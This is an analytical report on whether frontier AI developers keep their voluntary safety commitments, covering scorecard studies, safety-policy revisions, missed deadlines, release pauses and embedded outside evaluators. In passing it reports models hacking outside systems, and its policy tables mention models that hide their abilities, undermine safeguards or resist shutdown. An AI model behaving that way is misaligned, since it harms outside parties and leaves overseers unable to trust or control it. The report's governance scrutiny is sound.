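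The threat of legislation was not enough either. British officials told device makers in 2018 that they would face legislation if they did not act, but most still did nothing. Many of these companies were small or foreign, and each could reasonably think that its own behaviour would not affect Parliament's decision. The carmakers had the same problem on a larger scale, because a company that made expensive cuts would still face the law if its rivals failed to make theirs.

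INPO's members overcame that problem, but under conditions that are hard to reproduce. There were only a few dozen operators, they mostly did not compete for customers, and each believed that another's accident could ruin it. In 2011 the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but acknowledged that oil companies compete with one another and guard their technology much more closely than nuclear operators do.

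Four cases cannot show which feature of a code matters most. INPO had a clear standard, inspections, financial consequences and a powerful regulator, so nobody can tell how well it would have worked if one had been missing. The cases are also not a random sample. Writers on self-regulation discuss INPO because it is the famous success, and the carmakers' promise and the device code are well documented partly because laws replaced them.

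Single cases are better at disproving general claims than at proving them. Responsible Care shows that certification by outside auditors does not necessarily reduce pollution, and the carmakers' promise shows that companies can miss a precise public target even when explicitly threatened with legislation. INPO makes it hard to argue that self-regulation is always for show. The evidence that codes work better when they have strict rules and a regulator behind them comes mainly from the reviews, which cover many more programmes, though nearly all of them are environmental.

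## Do frontier AI developers keep their voluntary commitments?

Frontier AI developers keep some of their voluntary commitments, mostly those that are easy to keep or that customers reward. At least 12 companies have published safety policies, and several have added safeguards that took significant effort. But other companies missed a deadline they had agreed to, some safety reports came out weeks after the models they describe, and the leading developers have made their hardest promises conditional on what rivals do. Outsiders know much less about what companies do internally, because researchers mostly score what the companies publish.

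### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to:

- have internal and external "red teams" attack their models to find weaknesses;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
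- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The White House document was three pages long and included no test for whether a company had done enough and no way to monitor progress.

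The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more precise. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

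Such a framework is a frontier safety policy. Anthropic had published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding".

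### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the 2023 commitments. It turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

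Scores ranged from 13% for Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three criteria. (The results section gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible if only five companies scored above zero and none met more than two criteria.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a US government institute test their models.

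A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not necessarily that it broke one. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and companies have good reason not to describe exactly how they guard their model weights. Other scores are probably too generous. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but companies that make no images or sound automatically received full marks, and the eight that do averaged 84%. Meta's partnerships with child protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

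The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also said, in a November update, that companies had kept earlier promises inconsistently. It cited one study, which reported the same strongest and weakest commitments, so it almost certainly relied on the same evidence.

### Scoring the safety policies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, asked how much the companies' own policies promise. Working at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, they scored 12 policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A vague phrase such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight:

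| Group | What a good policy would contain | Median score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and scenarios for how harm could occur | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A maximum acceptable risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards specified in advance, with checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
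| Risk governance | Clear responsibility for decisions, audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere was last with 8%. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its policy, which is a reason for caution about its third place. Anthropic's score predates the major rewrite of its policy in 2026.

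Low scores are unsurprising because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience. But the last column of the table shows that most companies could promise much more without devising new provisions. A company that copied the best provision any rival had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. None of the companies had a real process for finding new kinds of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. The 2026 accord includes commitments to internal checks and board oversight, which address some of these gaps, at least for the companies that signed it.

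Stelling and colleagues rated companies' promises, not their conduct, so a company can score badly on this scale and still keep every promise it has made. The ranking also depends on what is counted. Their study put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors such as published research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 covered an even wider range of practices and gave no company more than a C+.

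In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety policies in 2025, and noted that most risk management was still voluntary. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and rated voluntary commitments the weakest in design, even though they govern the most capable systems in practice. Rost was the only rater and presents the results as hypotheses.

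Evidence about conduct has come mainly from journalists and investigators. According to Basu, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A scorecard based on published documents could not have detected this.

### Missed deadlines and late reports

The Seoul deadline is the clearest test because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. Stelling and colleagues found that six signatories had not published one by the time of their study: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. None of them faced a penalty. Some may have internal policies. Mistral, for instance, may have given one to the AI Office as a signatory of the GPAI Code.

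xAI met the deadline with a draft and then weakened it. The draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version in August left out. In between, xAI released Grok 4, whose scores on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The company also released it without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. The card appeared about six weeks later.

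More established developers have been late too. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Google's explanation depended on the meaning of "release" and OpenAI's on the meaning of "frontier", and no outside body had the authority to decide whether they were right. California's SB 53 has since required the largest developers to publish a report on each new frontier model.

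### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's original policy assigned safeguards to each level of capability. If the company could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, list other things that Anthropic loosened:

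- Security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing model weights became a recommendation to the whole industry. It had been Anthropic's own commitment.
- Anthropic no longer promises a full written case that the risks are acceptable once a model can do the work of a junior researcher.
- References to radiological and nuclear weapons and to cyber operations disappeared, without an explanation.

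The same version kept the safeguards already in place and added new duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it decided to go ahead. The report must also cover models Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and grade its own progress. It also promised a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

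Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected capability thresholds to be clear, but its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and passing did not prove that they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and the strictest security might be impossible without their help. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes.

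Anthropic's central argument is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, but Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose.

Critics saw a breach of trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Defenders can point to an escape clause in the old policy, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. From 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. But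 the clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think many people understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

Their view of version 3.0 improved as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they argue that a company that must pause when it declares that a threshold has been reached has a reason not to declare it. An openly conditional promise avoids that problem, but a pause would have been a much stronger warning to governments than a report explaining why the developer carried on.

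Anthropic had raised similar suspicions in May 2025, when it narrowed the range of insiders that its next level of security had to stop, eight days before releasing the first model that needed that level. Anyone assessing a revision may therefore learn as much from its timing as from its content.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers had made their policies depend on rivals before Anthropic's rewrite:

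| Revision | Loosened | Tightened | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is no longer a tracked risk; OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | New research categories, such as models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards; OpenAI must announce any relaxation | Focus on severe, measurable new risks, and deal with persuasion through usage rules |
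| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Recommended security levels for each threshold; an approach to deceptive models | One company's security achieves little if others do not follow |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No major promise | Harmful manipulation added; more attention to models that resist shutdown; safety reviews before some large internal uses | New research on these risks |
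| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promise to pause; strictest security | Risk Reports, public roadmap | Rivals, unclear thresholds, slow governments |

Clauses about rivals protect a company from bearing the burden of a safeguard alone, but they could also let every other developer relax its own safeguards after a single careless release. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening. OpenAI's clause partly guards against it by requiring the company to confirm that the risks have changed and then say publicly what it is doing.

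Developers have revised their policies in different directions. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its policy tracks five months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. OpenAI has since taken the task back on by signing the GPAI Code, which covers harmful manipulation.

### A threshold in November, and then a pause

Anthropic changed its policy four more times between April and July 2026. One change revised the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, according to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Under version 3.4, the company has reached this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause.

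In this definition, "twice" the speed means two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times more effective in a year, twice the speed would make it 81 times more effective (9 × 9).

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this claim on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said in a safety report that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but outsiders cannot check either.

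At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, carry out ambitious security research and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even a state could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Under the pre-2026 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it lacked a required safeguard at such a threshold, unless the escape clause applied.

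On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is probably the strongest example of voluntary restraint by a leading developer, and it came nine months after the company deleted its promise to pause.

The pause is also narrower than the old promise. A company that stops general releases can still train more powerful models and use them internally, where the automation of research takes place. Anthropic's chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and argues for slowing it down instead. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped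 after the announcement, which came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its allies. Both facts make the pause weaker evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue for safety, though neither shows that the motive was commercial.

### Other releases that developers delayed or restricted

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated the stricter safeguards its policy prescribed for that case, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic says it developed these filters to comply with the policy. Bengio and colleagues report that several other developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out the same danger. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model with downloadable weights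 so that it could run more safety tests, and it released the model in August.

Developers have sometimes shown restraint that was not based on their policies. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, two months after the company removed cyber operations from its policy. This could mean that developers take risks seriously even when their policies don't require it. It also means that a cautious decision is not necessarily evidence that a policy works.

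The goals in Anthropic's roadmap are easier to track. In February 2026 the company set a goal of becoming better, by January 2027, at finding ways around its own filters than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with several months of reports from outside participants. It was a difficult research goal, and the company had expressed only moderate confidence in reaching it. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. Another goal is to publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

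### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Agreements announced in late 2026 could provide the information about conduct that the scorecards lack. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from the non-profit METR would have access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

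| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | They publish independently |
| Company's control | May require narrow redactions | May redact confidential information and request delays |

An evaluator with this kind of access could see whether a team skipped a test or managers overruled a warning. Someone outside the company would have to wait for a leak or a lawsuit to find out. METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger because its access is not limited to particular projects, although Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI has the advantage of working with several organisations whose different skills may help them notice different problems.

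Comparing embedded evaluators with bank examiners is generous to the companies. A bank cannot refuse an examination, and the examiners' agency can order it to change. Embedded evaluators have no such power, and the companies could end or narrow these arrangements because no law requires them. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to criticise it harshly. In his November essay, Amodei proposes making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation, which would at least stop companies from ending or narrowing the arrangements at will.

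### What would have happened without the commitments?

Some of these practices predate any promise to a government. OpenAI published the results of outside red-teaming for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments. All 16 companies studied by Wang and colleagues reported what their models can do, which the researchers note the market clearly rewards. They also suspect that the first companies to sign scored well because their business practices already fitted the commitments. Studies of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same selection problem.

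The Seoul deadline offers better evidence of influence. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with published policies that September, and 13 others that had promised one by February 2025. Little more than a year later, at least 12 companies had policies, more than half of which dated from 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, published none. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft had no obvious commercial reason to publish a policy on catastrophic risk in February 2025, so the commitment probably led several companies to publish policies, or at least to publish them sooner.

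It is much less certain that the policies changed how companies build and release models. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are the best candidate for such a change, because its policy described the danger in advance and the company added the safeguards when it could no longer rule that danger out. Fear of a scandal or a lawsuit might have led it to add the same filters, however. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its own, and that California, New York and the EU later wrote such policies into their rules. Amodei says Anthropic influences other companies partly through hiring, because they become more interested in a safety practice when people who turned them down say they preferred Anthropic for it. That is plausible in an industry short of researchers, but it is the account of one executive with a stake in the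 claim.

On the sceptical reading, companies made promises when the dangers were distant and weakened them as the dangers came closer. They were best at keeping promises to do what they would have done anyway, and those that missed a deadline faced no consequences. The companies most likely to need the most demanding promise, to stop if a model could not be made safe, have made it conditional. The promises may also help the companies avoid legislation.

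On a favourable reading, developers have made progress since early 2023, when none had a public policy setting out which capabilities would trigger which safeguards. Critics can now compare versions of these policies line by line, which is why xAI's deletion of thresholds and Anthropic's deletion of a promise became controversial. Developers have also restricted or delayed several releases, and two have given outsiders access.

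The favourable reading is more convincing about openness. The commitments probably led companies to explain more, and to introduce some safeguards earlier. The sceptical reading is more convincing about restraint, because there is no clear public case in which a policy stopped a leading developer from releasing a finished model it wanted to release. Such a case might stay secret, since a company that fixes or shelves a model has no need to announce it, but embedded evaluators could see it.
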